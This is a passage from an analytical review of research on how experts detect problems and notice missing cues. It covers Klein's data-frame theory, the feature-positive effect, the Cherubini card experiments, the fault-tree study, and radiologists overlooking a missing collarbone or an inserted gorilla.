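In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues object that this takes the discrepancies for granted. Someone has to see a discrepancy before it can be added to anything, and they think this is often the hardest part. They give the example of a nurse who was looking after a baby born about 15 weeks early and noticed fine tremors on one side and slight tongue movements that looked like sucking. Sucking is a healthy sign in most newborns, but a baby born so early doesn't normally have that reflex, and only someone who knew this would see the movement as a discrepancy. The nurse suspected seizures, and by the third night she had persuaded a doctor to order tests, which found a serious bleed.

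The objection is stronger when a cue is absent, because a missing event has no size of its own. The silence around the cruiser could add to a person's total only if they expected messages, so the size of the discrepancy depends on their frame.

Klein and colleagues also disagree with Cowan about how discrepancies add up. They suspect that someone who has seen several small discrepancies and is still not worried has been explaining them away and becoming more committed to the frame. Further evidence then has little effect until the person suddenly gives the frame up. Suppose the threshold for noticing a problem is 10 points, and an operator meets four minor anomalies worth 2 points each, then a major one worth 7. On Cowan's model, the major anomaly raises the operator's total from 8 to 15, so the operator notices a problem. A colleague who meets only the major anomaly stays at 7 and does not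 notice. On the data-frame account, the colleague is more likely to notice, because the operator has had four chances to explain anomalies away and become more committed to the frame.

The incidents can't settle the disagreement. Klein and colleagues reviewed their 1,000 or more stored incidents and conducted only eight new interviews, five about wildland fires and three about gallbladder operations. They deliberately concentrated on subtle cues, which are the most challenging, so the review was unlikely to show how often ordinary discrepancies simply accumulate. They write that none of their cases fitted Cowan's framework, but they also concede that some cases with several anomalies are consistent with it. They suggest that the anomalies in those cases mattered because they formed a pattern. They also point out that Cowan based his model on no empirical data, so neither side had tested its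 account against the other's.

Their own paper includes accumulation as one of three ways to start questioning a frame. The others are a direct contradiction, such as a large raid appearing on radar from an unexpected direction, and a subtle cue whose meaning the person recognizes. They list the absence of an event as one reason a cue can be subtle. They dispute only Cowan's claim that accumulation is the general mechanism, and their argument on that narrower point is persuasive.

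### Expertise, stance and attention

If the discrepancy depends on the person, the theory needs to explain why one person sees it and another misses it. Klein and colleagues name three factors.

Experts know from experience what to expect, like the fire commander who was waiting for white smoke. Experience also helps people judge whether they can trust the absence of a signal. Operators of nuclear plants, for example, need to know which sensors are broken or under repair before they can decide what a normal reading on the control panel means. The same knowledge can do harm, because it gives experts more ways to explain away a missing cue that conflicts with what they believe.

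Stance is the attitude with which a person watches a situation. It ranges from denial that anything could go wrong, through confidence and alertness, to panic at every minor sign. Fatigue, workload and anxiety can change it. Skilled weather forecasters often arrive at work looking for "the problem of the day", the unsettled part of the weather that will need watching. Less skilled forecasters more often try to make the best estimate. A forecaster who is looking for trouble has a reason to ask what should have happened by now.

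The idea that stance helps people notice cues is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Klein and colleagues report that in half of the neonatal incidents, the nurses were already in a vigilant state that helped them see what early cues meant. But the nurses described that state afterwards, when they knew the baby had been ill. The figure also has no comparison group. If nurses are vigilant on half of all shifts, vigilance in half the incidents suggests no advantage.

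Expertise and stance work partly through attention, meaning what a person monitors, scans for and ignores. Attention matters especially for absences because a call that never comes can't interrupt someone who is busy with something else, as a loud alarm can. The person has to keep the expectancy in mind or return to it at the right moment, as the surgeon did by allowing another five minutes to find the duct. Klein and colleagues describe attention as part of detecting problems but did not measure it in these incidents, so the link between what experts know and what they remember to check is largely an inference.

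### Does a person have to know what is wrong before noticing it?

Klein and colleagues admit that their account seems circular. Some signs of trouble become clear only to a person who already suspects a problem, yet those signs are supposed to raise the suspicion. They compare this to the philosopher Harald Höffding's 1889 puzzle about how anyone can recognize a thing before knowing what it is. They respond that noticing the cue and reinterpreting the situation may be a single act. In their view, the experienced nurse saw that the baby was in trouble as part of seeing the skin as mottled, and did not have to work it out afterward.

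This may well describe the experience correctly, but it makes the theory harder to test. On this account, a nurse who notices the sepsis must have reframed the situation, and a trainee who misses it must have lacked another frame. The only evidence about the frame is whether the person noticed, which is what the frame is supposed to explain. Researchers could avoid this circularity by first asking people what they expect to happen next. They could then leave out an event that some people named and test whether those people notice its absence more often than people who had not named it.

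The theory also leaves unclear where sensemaking begins. Sieck and colleagues hold that an anomaly or an uncertainty usually triggers sensemaking, which their early version of the theory treated as deliberate and conscious. In *Problem detection*, noticing the anomaly is itself part of sensemaking, and the nurse does it at a glance. If deliberate effort starts only after a surprise, the theory still needs an account of how people notice the anomaly that surprises them.

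Absent cues avoid some of this circularity, a point that *Problem detection* does not make. To see mottled skin as a sign of sepsis, the nurse may have needed the idea of sepsis. The fire commander did not need another theory to notice that the white smoke was missing. His original frame, that the hoses were hitting the seat of the fire, had led him to expect the smoke, so its absence gave him reason to doubt that frame. Similarly, the lieutenant above the burning basement left the house without suspecting where the fire was. Both cases suggest that people can doubt one frame before they have another, so the claim that noticing a problem is the same as reframing it is too strong, at least for absent cues.

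### Which predictions could fail?

The claim that people interpret events through some kind of frame is too general to be proved wrong, but some of the theory's more specific claims could be. The most precise is Klein and colleagues' prediction that conclusive evidence against a frame will have less effect if it follows a series of minor anomalies that a person can explain away. An experimenter could give two groups the same conclusive evidence but show only one group the minor anomalies first. If that group gave up the wrong frame sooner, the result would favour Cowan. The point at which a person finally gives up a frame is a less useful test unless the theory predicts it in advance, because otherwise a sudden change of mind at any moment would fit the theory.

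They also expect that changing people's expertise, stance or attention can improve or worsen detection, and that people who receive a computer's assessment will be slower to notice early trouble than people who build their own.

As Commoncog describes it, the 2007 chapter also predicts that experts adopt a frame early and drop it quickly if its specific expectancies fail. People who try to keep an open mind do worse, because without a frame they have no clear expectancies. Commoncog says that a single expert who works by keeping an open mind would falsify the theory. That is a bold standard, but the article also advises anyone who finds such an expert to check whether the person is really among the best. If experts who keep an open mind can always be judged not to be top performers, the claim can't be falsified. Testing it requires a measure of expertise that researchers fix beforehand.

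### The FOCUS experiments

Sieck and colleagues ran three experiments in information operations, the military work of informing and influencing people. The experiments tested whether experts use different processes from novices to make sense of situations or just know more.

Experiment 1 was a reanalysis of sessions in which 11 officers, five of whom their commander had designated as experts, read situation reports based on peacekeeping in Bosnia. In one scenario, an unresolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to cholera. The officers thought aloud, and after every few reports they summarized what they believed was happening. Coders divided these summaries into single statements and sorted the ones about understanding the situation.

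| Activity | Novices' statements | Experts' statements |
|---|---|---|
| Elaborating a frame | 61% | 64% |
| Questioning a frame | 37% | 32% |
| Comparing frames | 2% | 5% |

The small differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.58). This fits the claim that experts and novices use the same processes, but 11 people are far too few to show that no difference exists. Experts seemed to hedge less and to work out what was happening before proposing what to do, but these differences weren't significant at the conventional 0.05 level either.

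The most important result for missing cues is that the coders never used their code for anomalies, which covered surprise and inconsistencies between facts. The statements they counted as questioning were requests for information, admissions of not understanding, or remarks that an understanding had changed. The coders therefore found no instance of the event that is supposed to make a person doubt a frame, although the officers may have felt surprise while reading and left it out of their summaries.

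Experiments 2a and 2b used the same 60 people: 20 laypeople, 23 officers who had nearly finished their training, and 17 people with field experience, including four nominated as experts by their peers. Each person read two scenarios based on real incidents that officers had at first misinterpreted.

Experiment 2a was about an Afghan governor. Official reports said he had associated with adversaries of the United States, and he had been out of town for two or three weeks, but he otherwise seemed to support the government. He was actually trying to improve relations between factions.

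| | Laypeople | Trainees | Field experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average initial confidence in their understanding | 53% | 69% | 71% |
| Average number of explanations considered | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.41 |
| Questioned evidence against the governor | 45% | 65% | 77% |
| Said that judgement should wait for more evidence | 30% | 57% | 59% |
| Considered that he was being pragmatic, the correct explanation | 5% | 0% | 12% |

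More than half of the experienced group recommended suspending judgement, and the group considered more explanations than the trainees did. Both results fit poorly with the prediction of early commitment, but the experienced group was also more confident than the laypeople, which fits it better. Sieck and colleagues call the evidence on fixation mixed, which seems right. The coders agreed on only 56% of their initial ratings for suspended judgement. Trainees also recommended suspending judgement about as often as experienced officers did, so training may teach people to say this. Several participants, including some nominated by their peers, denied that the field had any experts yet.

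The scenario also included absences, although the researchers did not analyse them separately. Four of the six facts in the governor's favour were things he lacked, such as a military background, any record of drug trafficking, or known ties to adversaries. Participants questioned the evidence in his favour only 25% of the time, much less than the evidence against him. They may have accepted "no record" without asking who would have kept one, or they may just have examined accusations more carefully than favourable evidence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

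Experiment 2b came closer to testing what people do with an absence. In the scenario, US forces in Kosovo had been escorting a bus that took Serb students to college. As the forces reduced the escort from two armoured vehicles to none, with a guard on the bus instead, the number of riders fell from 60–80 a day to 10. The missing riders were identified as the main problem by 73% of participants, and experience made no difference to this. But five of the 17 participants with field experience asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with three of the other 43, and the same numbers asked whether someone other than the students was making the decision. (These counts follow from the percentages in the report.) The students' mothers were keeping them off the bus. Only three of the 60 participants thought of the family, and field experience did not improve accuracy.

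So experience was associated with asking better questions about an absence, although this result is based on eight people for each question. The absence was easy to notice because the scenario gave the number of riders at each stage, whereas the commander on the cruiser received no report that the other ships were silent. The experiment supports the theory's account of questioning a frame once something is plainly missing, but it does not show whether experts are better at noticing an absence that nobody mentions.

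### Prompting people to question a frame

Lehman (2024), in *The Question of Questioning*, a dissertation at Michigan Technological University, studied what gets people to question a frame. She focused on counterfactual thinking, which means imagining how things could have been different. One important factor is mutability, or how easily a person can imagine changing a detail of a situation. In seven studies, Lehman examined how well people question their frames without help and tested a model of how mutability, ambiguity and available alternatives affect questioning. She also tried three strategies for encouraging it, then applied one of them to academic hiring.

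In *Easy Does It*, Lehman and Veinott (2022) had earlier asked people to explain and rate ambiguous social situations. They treated a person's rating of how likely an unexpected outcome was as a sign of questioning the frame. The strongest correlation they examined was between this rating and how easily the person could come up with explanations. That fits the idea that people doubt a frame more readily when they can think of another. But the correlation doesn't show which comes first, since people who already have doubts may find it easier to think of alternatives.

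These situations were ambiguous rather than missing an expected event, so applying the method to absences takes a further step. A nurse might ask herself, "If this baby were becoming ill, what would be different by now?" The question could make her look for a response whose absence she would otherwise not have noticed. But it only helps if she knows how a healthy baby responds. A trainee who lacks this knowledge could ask it and still not know what to look for.

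## Why is an absence harder to notice than a presence?

The commander at the plastics factory knew to expect white smoke, so he could tell when it was late. People in laboratory experiments rarely have anything so specific to expect. In most of these experiments, they make less use of a missing feature than of a present one, which is called the feature-positive effect. Psychologists first described it in animals learning to tell two displays apart.

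### Learning from a missing dot

Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury reported experiments in which pigeons pecked at a lighted key for food. On some trials the key had a black dot. One group of birds (feature-positive) got food only for pecking when the dot was there, and the other (feature-negative) only for pecking when it was missing. Both groups saw the same two displays, and the dot was equally informative about food for both, but the feature-positive birds were clearly better at learning when to peck and when not to.

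Part of the reason may be where the birds peck. If the dot signals food, a pigeon can peck at the dot, and it has no target when the dot is gone. If the dot's absence signals food, the pigeon pecks at a lighted key that looks much the same on the trials without food. In a later experiment that recorded where pecks landed, pigeons' learning about a small feature was related to how much they pecked at it. Feature-positive birds learned faster than feature-negative birds when the feature covered 0.5% of the display, but this reversed when it covered 7%. Pigeons can therefore learn quite well from an absence if the missing feature is large enough.

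Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported the feature-positive effect in adult humans in 1980. *Concepts*, a class exercise from Tufts University, shows roughly how large it can be. Students choose the "correct" number in each of a series of pairs and find out immediately whether they were right. For example, one number in each pair might contain a 7. In the feature-positive version, the number with the 7 is correct, and the vast majority of students work this out within ten trials. In the feature-negative version, the number without the 7 is correct, and a student will almost certainly not work this out within 20 trials. The gap is striking because the pairs are identical in the two versions, although these figures are a teacher's expectations, not counted results.

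In the feature-negative version, students can see a 7 on the wrong number in every pair, so poor eyesight or inattention can't be the whole explanation. More likely, students look for something the correct numbers share, and those numbers share only the lack of a 7. This fits research showing that people learn a concept more easily from examples of it than from examples of what it isn't.

### Finding the plain circle

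Vision has a similar asymmetry. People find a circle with a line through it equally fast however many plain circles surround it. But when they look for one plain circle among circles with lines, their search time rises steadily with the number of circles.

The usual explanation is that the visual system registers simple features, such as lines, across the whole scene at once. A line through one circle therefore produces a signal that stands out when the other circles are plain. A plain circle among crossed ones produces no such signal, so people have to check the circles one by one. If they check N circles in random order and stop at the target, they check (N + 1)/2 on average, which is 6.5 for 12 circles and 12.5 for 24. If none of the 24 circles is plain, they have to check them all to be sure.

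A clerk can quickly spot one signed form in a stack of unsigned ones, though finding one unsigned form in a stack of signed ones takes a search. But if the clerk already knows which form to check, one look is enough.

### Do people give absent clues enough weight?

Noticing an absence is only useful if a person treats it as evidence. People who judge whether two things are related tend to rely most on the cases where both occur. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether nurses' worry predicts illness in their patients. It needs four counts: worried nurses whose patients fell ill, worried nurses whose patients stayed well, and the same two counts for nurses who were not worried. Relying most on the first count can be reasonable when both worry and illness are rare, but it can also make people see a link that doesn't exist.

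In *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues directly tested whether people underweight absent clues when choosing between two hypotheses. The title refers to a Sherlock Holmes story in which a police inspector overlooks the significance of a dog that did not bark at an intruder. Psychologists had often cited the story as an example of a common error, but there was very little evidence that the error was common.

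The researchers gave 126 students 18 problems about two decks of 100 cards. A table stated how many cards in each deck had a given letter on them, and each letter appeared independently of the others. The experimenter had picked a deck at random and drawn one card. The students learned which letters were on the card and which were not, and chose the deck it had probably come from or answered that both were equally likely. One of the problems used these decks:

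| | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in deck 1 with this letter | 90 | 70 | 95 | 96 |
| Cards in deck 2 with this letter | 2 | 22 | 10 | 10 |

The card had a B and a C but no D or F. The two printed letters favour deck 1 by (0.90/0.02) × (0.70/0.22), or about 143 to 1. The two missing letters favour deck 2 by (0.90/0.05) × (0.90/0.04), or 405 to 1, because D and F each appear on nearly every card in deck 1. Together, the clues favour deck 2 by about 2.8 to 1, a probability of about 74%. On this problem and a similar one, 26% of the answers were correct, and 54% named the deck that the printed letters favoured.

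In all 18 problems the present letters pointed to one deck and the absent letters to the other. The problems differed in which set of letters was stronger. These are the average results:

| Correct answer | Chose the deck suggested by present letters | Chose the deck suggested by absent letters | Answered "equally likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deck suggested by present letters | 64% | 21% | 15% |
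| Deck suggested by absent letters | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 31% | 29% |

The students were right about 64% of the time when the present letters were decisive and about 27% of the time when the absent letters were decisive. Guessing at random among the three answers would have been right 33% of the time. The absent letters had some effect, since the students chose the deck suggested by the present letters a little less often when it was wrong, but the effect was far smaller than it should have been.

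Cherubini and colleagues thought the form of the table might be to blame, because students who knew only how many cards had a D would have to subtract to find out how many did not. So one group of 42 students saw how many cards had each letter, another saw how many did not, and a third saw both figures. The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Even students who saw only the numbers of cards without each letter were right just 26% of the time when the absent letters were decisive.

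The more informative the absent letters were, the less often students chose the deck those letters favoured (a correlation of about −0.5 across the 18 problems). The students may have been following the present letters, which pointed the other way. In each problem the present and absent letters were about equally informative when taken separately, so strong absent clues always came with strong present clues. The correlation therefore doesn't show that strong absent clues put people off.

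The experiment is good evidence of a bias in how people weigh clues, because the students were told exactly which letters were missing and so could not have overlooked them. It is weaker evidence of how large the bias is in practice. The problems were difficult, with two sets of very strong clues almost cancelling out, and they used arbitrary letters, so the students could not draw on knowledge of the world. Cherubini and colleagues say that measuring the effect in practical settings will take further research.

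They also point out that the bias could combine with a common habit in testing ideas. People who want to know whether a hypothesis is true tend to look for signs that would be likely if it were. They count such a sign in favour of the hypothesis when they find it, but the feature-positive effect makes them give too little weight to its absence, which should count against the hypothesis. Someone who does this repeatedly will become too confident in their initial hypothesis, even if they looked in all the right places.

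### Physicians and normal findings

Doctors often have to use absences in diagnosis. In a patient with an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes are a sign of one particular cause, Graves' disease. If the eyes look normal, the doctor has a reason to suspect another cause. "Normal eyes" and "no bulging eyes" describe the same finding, so a doctor ought to give both descriptions the same weight.

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead tested physicians in a real clinic in 1981. According to Cherubini and colleagues, this was the only earlier study they could find that directly tested the use of absent clues in judging hypotheses, and it found no significant tendency to underestimate absent symptoms. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because symptoms in real patients are correlated. If patients without a fever always had a rash, a doctor who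 paid attention only to the rash would seem to use the missing fever well.

Two years later, in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings*, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1983) suggested three reasons why physicians misuse normal findings: clinicians may have difficulty processing "absent problems" (which would be the feature-positive effect), patients emphasize what is abnormal, and confusing epidemiological terms discourage doctors from recognizing relevant normal findings. Either of the last two could produce the same errors in a doctor who had no difficulty with absences. The two papers therefore leave open whether medical experience protects against the bias in the card experiment.

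Both papers also concern findings that a doctor has already looked for. A normal result is recorded on the chart, so the doctor only has to interpret it. Realizing that nobody has examined the eyes is harder.

### The pruned fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied whether people notice gaps that nobody points out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered why a car might not start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". Some people saw the full tree, and others saw one with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated what percentage of starting failures belonged to each branch they could see.

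If people had fully allowed for the missing branches, the "other" category would have absorbed everything assigned to those branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures for college students and for professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. The last row of the table is calculated from those figures.

| | Students | Students | Mechanics |
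|---|---|---|---|
| Branches removed | Starting, ignition, mischief | Battery, fuel, engine | Starting, ignition, mischief |
| "Other" on the full tree | 7.8% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| "Other" on the pruned tree | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| What "other" should have been | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| Share of the removed percentage that moved to "other" | 16% | 28% | 41% |

The students who saw no starting or ignition branch gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches that remained. Their average estimate for the battery was 43%, compared with 26% among people who saw the full tree. In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a car less likely to fail to start.

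Slovic and colleagues write that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the deletions as laypeople, but their results suggest the mechanics did better than that. With the same branches missing, mechanics moved to "other" about two and a half times as large a share of what belonged there as students did. They still left more than half of it in the wrong place, which is a poor result for people who repair ignition systems. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so it is hard to know how much better than the students they were.

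A low figure for "other" doesn't prove that people overlooked the missing branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, give three possible explanations. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may think of them but be unsure where they belong (ambiguity), so a mechanic might count a faulty starter under "battery". Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important causes (credibility).

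The instructions gave people a good reason for such trust. They described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies" and added that these branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Someone who took this at face value would reasonably expect the "other" category to be small. The second experiment is harder to explain by trust alone, because believing that a list covers the main causes gives people no reason to think that cars break down less often. They would have a reason to think so if they had failed to think of half the causes.

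Related experiments find that people generally judge a possibility more probable when it is described in more detail, and experience doesn't prevent this. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the chance that a missing person was outside the search area. Those who considered five ways the person could have left the area then raised their estimates. They presumably already knew that people can leave a search area, but this knowledge affected their judgement more once they had specific ways in front of them.

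### Four explanations for the asymmetry

An absence has nothing in it to draw attention. This explanation fits visual search well, but it can't fully account for the card experiment, in which students read the names of the missing letters. Attention might still have played a part, because the students also saw a picture of the card, which showed only the letters that were present.

There are also far too many absences to check. A desk may have 30 objects on it, but it lacks millions of others. People can only check for things they have some reason to expect. This explains why the pruned fault tree was difficult, since people had to think of the missing branches themselves. It doesn't explain the errors with the cards, where at most three letters were missing and the experimenter named each one.

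Newman, Wolff and Hearst proposed that people pay more attention to presences because these are usually more informative. Most things are absent most of the time, so a presence tends to be more surprising. Suppose 10% of people with a disease have a rash, compared with 1% of people without the disease. A rash is then evidence of 10 to 1 in favour of the disease, but the lack of one is evidence of only 1.1 to 1 against it, so a doctor can ignore missing rashes with little harm. The reverse holds for a sign that nearly always accompanies the disease. If 99% of patients with the disease have a fever and 50% of other patients do, a fever is evidence of only about 2 to 1 in favour, but a normal temperature is evidence of 50 to 1 against, so ignoring it would be a serious mistake.

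Cherubini and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they made the present and absent letters equally informative on average, and people still favored the present ones. Second, they varied how many letters were present and absent, expecting people to pay more attention to absent letters when these were the minority. This reduced the preference for present letters only in problems where the two decks were equally likely. So rarity may explain why people and animals came to favor what is present, but people continue to do so even when that reason no longer applies.

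Finally, people may discount an absence because they are unsure they would have noticed the thing if it were there. Mazor and Schipper's experiments support this for perception, and such caution is often sensible. But the students with the cards had no reason for this doubt, because the experimenter guaranteed which letters were missing.

The card experiment therefore shows that people underweight absences even when they know about them, can list them and have no reason to doubt them. The other explanations could still be right, since they mostly concern how a person notices an absence or comes to trust it. None of these experiments tests all four explanations against one another.

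### How can experts notice absences, then?

Although absences are this hard to notice, the commanders and nurses in the field cases noticed them. The most plausible explanation is that they expected something specific, so they could check for one thing instead of searching for anything that might be missing. The commander at the plastics factory, for example, only had to watch the smoke.

This solves the problem of noticing an absence, but people can still give the absence too little weight. The commander in the naval exercise knew that most of the expected aircraft were missing, but he planned around the six that had appeared. The students with the cards made a similar error. By contrast, the commander who doubted the Exocet report gave more weight to the silence of several ships than to the one message he had received.

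Knowledge may explain some of this difference between the field and the laboratory. The Exocet commander knew why ships warn one another, whereas the students had only a table of numbers. Cherubini and colleagues suggest that the bias may matter most when people can't use what they already know about how clues are related. The choice of incidents probably explains some of the difference as well.

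Researchers have tested only parts of this explanation. The visual search experiments support the claim that an unguided search for a missing feature is slow, but they used circles, not fires or patients. The fault-tree study included real experts. The mechanics must all have known that cars have ignition systems, so their results suggest that knowing what belongs in a system isn't enough to notice what is missing from a diagram of it. The instructions asked people to think about what might stop a car from starting, but not to write down the causes before they looked at the tree. A written list would have given them specific causes to look for. Comparing mechanics who made such a list with mechanics who did not would test much more directly whether expectancies help experts notice what is missing.

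## When do experts fail to notice what is missing?

Experts can overlook the absence of something they know should be there, as the mechanics did with the ignition branch of the fault tree. In the best-known medical example, published in 2006, the Michigan State University radiologist E. James Potchen had more than 100 radiologists read a set of about 60 chest X-rays. One came from a patient with no left collarbone. When the radiologists believed that the films came from routine check-ups, about 60% did not notice that the bone was missing. According to Jerome Groopman's *How Doctors Think* (2007), more than 80% noticed when Potchen told them that the films were part of a search for cancer.

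Every radiologist knows that a normal chest film shows two collarbones, always in the same places. The readers therefore knew exactly what to expect, but most of them did not use that knowledge until the instructions gave them a reason to look at the bones, where cancer can spread.

This was one film with one missing bone, so it can't show how often radiologists miss absences, or that they missed the clavicle because it was absent. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of CT scans in which some patients had an extra rib. Only about 25% of the initial reports mentioned it. Some radiologists may have seen the rib and thought it not worth mentioning, but the result suggests that a radiologist focused on the lungs can overlook an extra bone as easily as a missing one.

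### The gorilla in the lung scan

Writers often pair the missing clavicle with a more famous experiment. In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Vo and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five chest CT scans. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules. The researchers had inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last scan, where it faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of reading errors. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

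This is inattentional blindness, the failure to notice a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. Anyone who attended to that patch of the image could have seen the gorilla without knowing any anatomy. But the missing clavicle left only an ordinary-looking patch of film, so a reader could notice the absence only by comparing the patch with what belongs there.

The likely causes differ too. People tracking one kind of object tend to filter out whatever looks unlike it. In laboratory experiments described by Hults and colleagues, people who followed black shapes and ignored white ones noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed when they followed the white shapes. The radiologists were looking for small bright spots, so they may have filtered out the gorilla because it was large and dark. This wouldn't explain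 why an expert misses an absent bone, which has no appearance to filter out. The 83% is therefore not an estimate of how often experts miss absences.

The gorilla study is also weak evidence about whether expertise helps. Drew and his co-authors tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla, while four of the 24 radiologists did. If expertise made no difference, there would still be about a 5% chance that all four people who noticed it were radiologists, so their small advantage could be chance. A much larger survey showed 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees a chest X-ray with a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart and asked for comments on the case. Only 34 (4.9%) reported the gorilla: 7.2% of trainees, 5.4% of specialists with up to ten years of experience, and about 3% of those with more. With so few people noticing, these differences could also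 be chance, but they don't suggest that experience helps.

Experience did seem to help when the unexpected object mattered to the job. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees failed to notice a gun in plain view on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Unlike the gorilla shown to radiologists, a gun in a car is something the job teaches people to look for.

### Searching for what the task names

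Clinically important findings are a fairer test of radiologists than a picture of a gorilla. Williams, Drew and their colleagues asked 50 radiologists to look for lung nodules in seven chest CT scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the 50, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the lymph nodes. Neither years of experience nor the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would report them. Williams told Imaging Technology News (2020) that she thought many of the radiologists were surprised to learn that they had missed something.

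More radiologists missed the breast mass than the lymph nodes, perhaps because the mass lay outside the chest wall, where there could be no nodules. An efficient search for nodules skips such places. Experience should make a search more efficient in this way, and so might make radiologists less likely to find anything other than nodules.

Experts can miss far fewer problems when they know what to look for. In a study of brain scans from 60 patients with lesions, neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients (about 93%). This difference is larger than most of the differences between novices and experts in this section. But because every patient had lesions, the study can't show how many false alarms the instruction would have produced in healthy people.

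Another study by Williams and colleagues doesn't fit this pattern. Radiologists read abdominal scans after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly, but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other one. They detected 44% of the abnormalities overall, and the researchers found no effect of expertise. One reason may be that radiologists don't rely entirely on the stated task to decide what to look for. They are also supposed to report incidental findings, which are significant findings other than the main target of the search. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of research on how clinicians read images, notes that radiologists are trained in these findings and may have specific search strategies for them.

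Demanding tasks narrow attention further. In one experiment, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a stray swab lay at the edge of the picture. Only 3 of the 39 who also had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who only watched. In another experiment, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head. Some saw the outlines of hidden structures drawn over the image, which made their steering more accurate. But only 1 of these 15 people noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and an exposed optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who worked without the outlines.

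Hults and colleagues think expertise could make people either more or less likely to notice something unexpected. An expert who finds the main task easy may have attention to spare, and knows what normal looks like, so might spot an anomaly more easily. A novice is less sure which parts of an image matter, so may look harder at parts an expert would dismiss. They suggest that training can make an unexpected object expected by changing what people search for, but might not improve their ability to notice what is truly unexpected. In a meta-analysis of 74 samples, some of the same researchers found that the usual tests of attention, memory and reasoning hardly predicted who would notice an unexpected object.

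All of these experiments except Potchen's concern things that were present. Applying their results to absences is an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a radiologist with no reason to look outside the chest wall misses a large mass there, she would presumably also fail to notice if something were missing there.

### Filling in the missing step

Searching for the wrong thing explains why experts don't look, but not how someone can read an account of an event from start to finish and come away believing that it included a step it left out. In 1979 the psychologists Gordon Bower, John Black and Terrence Turner published experiments on this error. They gave people short stories about routines, such as a visit to the doctor, and left out some of the usual actions. When people later recalled the stories, they included some of the missing actions. In a recognition test, they were also more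 confident of having read the missing actions than of having read actions that did not belong to the routine.

Bower and his co-authors explained this with scripts, which are one kind of frame in the data-frame account. A reader who recognizes a visit to the doctor recalls the whole script, and later can't reliably tell which parts were in the story. People made these errors more often after reading several stories built on the same routine, such as a visit to a doctor and a visit to a dentist.

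Readers are usually right to fill in steps that a text leaves out. If a man in a story eats in a restaurant and goes home, he probably paid, and a reader who stopped to ask about the bill would follow the story more slowly. Filling in becomes a problem when the reader has to check that each step took place. Suppose a senior nurse reads in a handover note that a patient came in with pneumonia and started penicillin. The note does not mention an allergy check. She has read hundreds of such notes, and in nearly all those cases someone had checked the patient's allergies. An hour later, she may wrongly remember that this note mentioned a check too. A new nurse comparing the note with a printed list would notice that it did not mention one.

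The example and the claim that the senior nurse would do worse are both invented. Bower, Black and Turner tested ordinary readers on everyday routines, not professionals on their own work. Their findings plausibly extend to professionals, because professionals have more detailed scripts to fill in from and because readers made more errors after reading more stories of the same type. But a professional may also know which steps people tend to skip, and could use the same script to check for them.

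But in another of their experiments, people remembered obstacles and other interruptions to a story's routine better than the routine actions. A script therefore seems to help people notice when a sequence visibly breaks down, but makes them more likely to miss a step left out of an account that otherwise runs smoothly. This fits the difference between the plastics-factory commander, who was watching a sequence stall, and someone who reads about the fire afterwards.

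### Explaining the discrepancy away

An expert who notices that something is missing may still explain it away. In the data-frame account, this is a way of preserving a frame. Paul Feltovich, Richard Coulson and Rand Spiro studied it in people learning difficult concepts, mainly in medicine, and called the arguments they used to deflect contrary evidence "knowledge shields". A student might decide that an awkward finding is a special case, or that it doesn't conflict with what he believes. People who know more can produce better arguments of this kind because they have more knowledge to draw on. But the evidence comes largely from learners, and it doesn't show that experts use shields more often than novices do.

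Fixation occurs when the shields keep working. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods, who studied accidents and near-accidents in complex systems, distinguished three forms. In the first, a person sticks to one explanation. In the second, he considers many explanations but never the right one. In the third, he keeps believing that everything is fine. The third is the most dangerous when something is missing, because the lack of an expected sign rarely forces anyone to act.

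Absences are also easier to excuse than things that are present. A commander has to account for smoke coming from the eaves, but if white smoke has not appeared, he can reasonably suppose that it is late for as long as he is willing to wait. The cruiser commander in the naval exercise reasoned this way about the missing aircraft. In an office, someone who can't find a required check in a file can similarly assume that a colleague probably recorded it somewhere else. The mental deadlines of the firefighter and the surgeon work against such excuses by setting in advance how long to wait.

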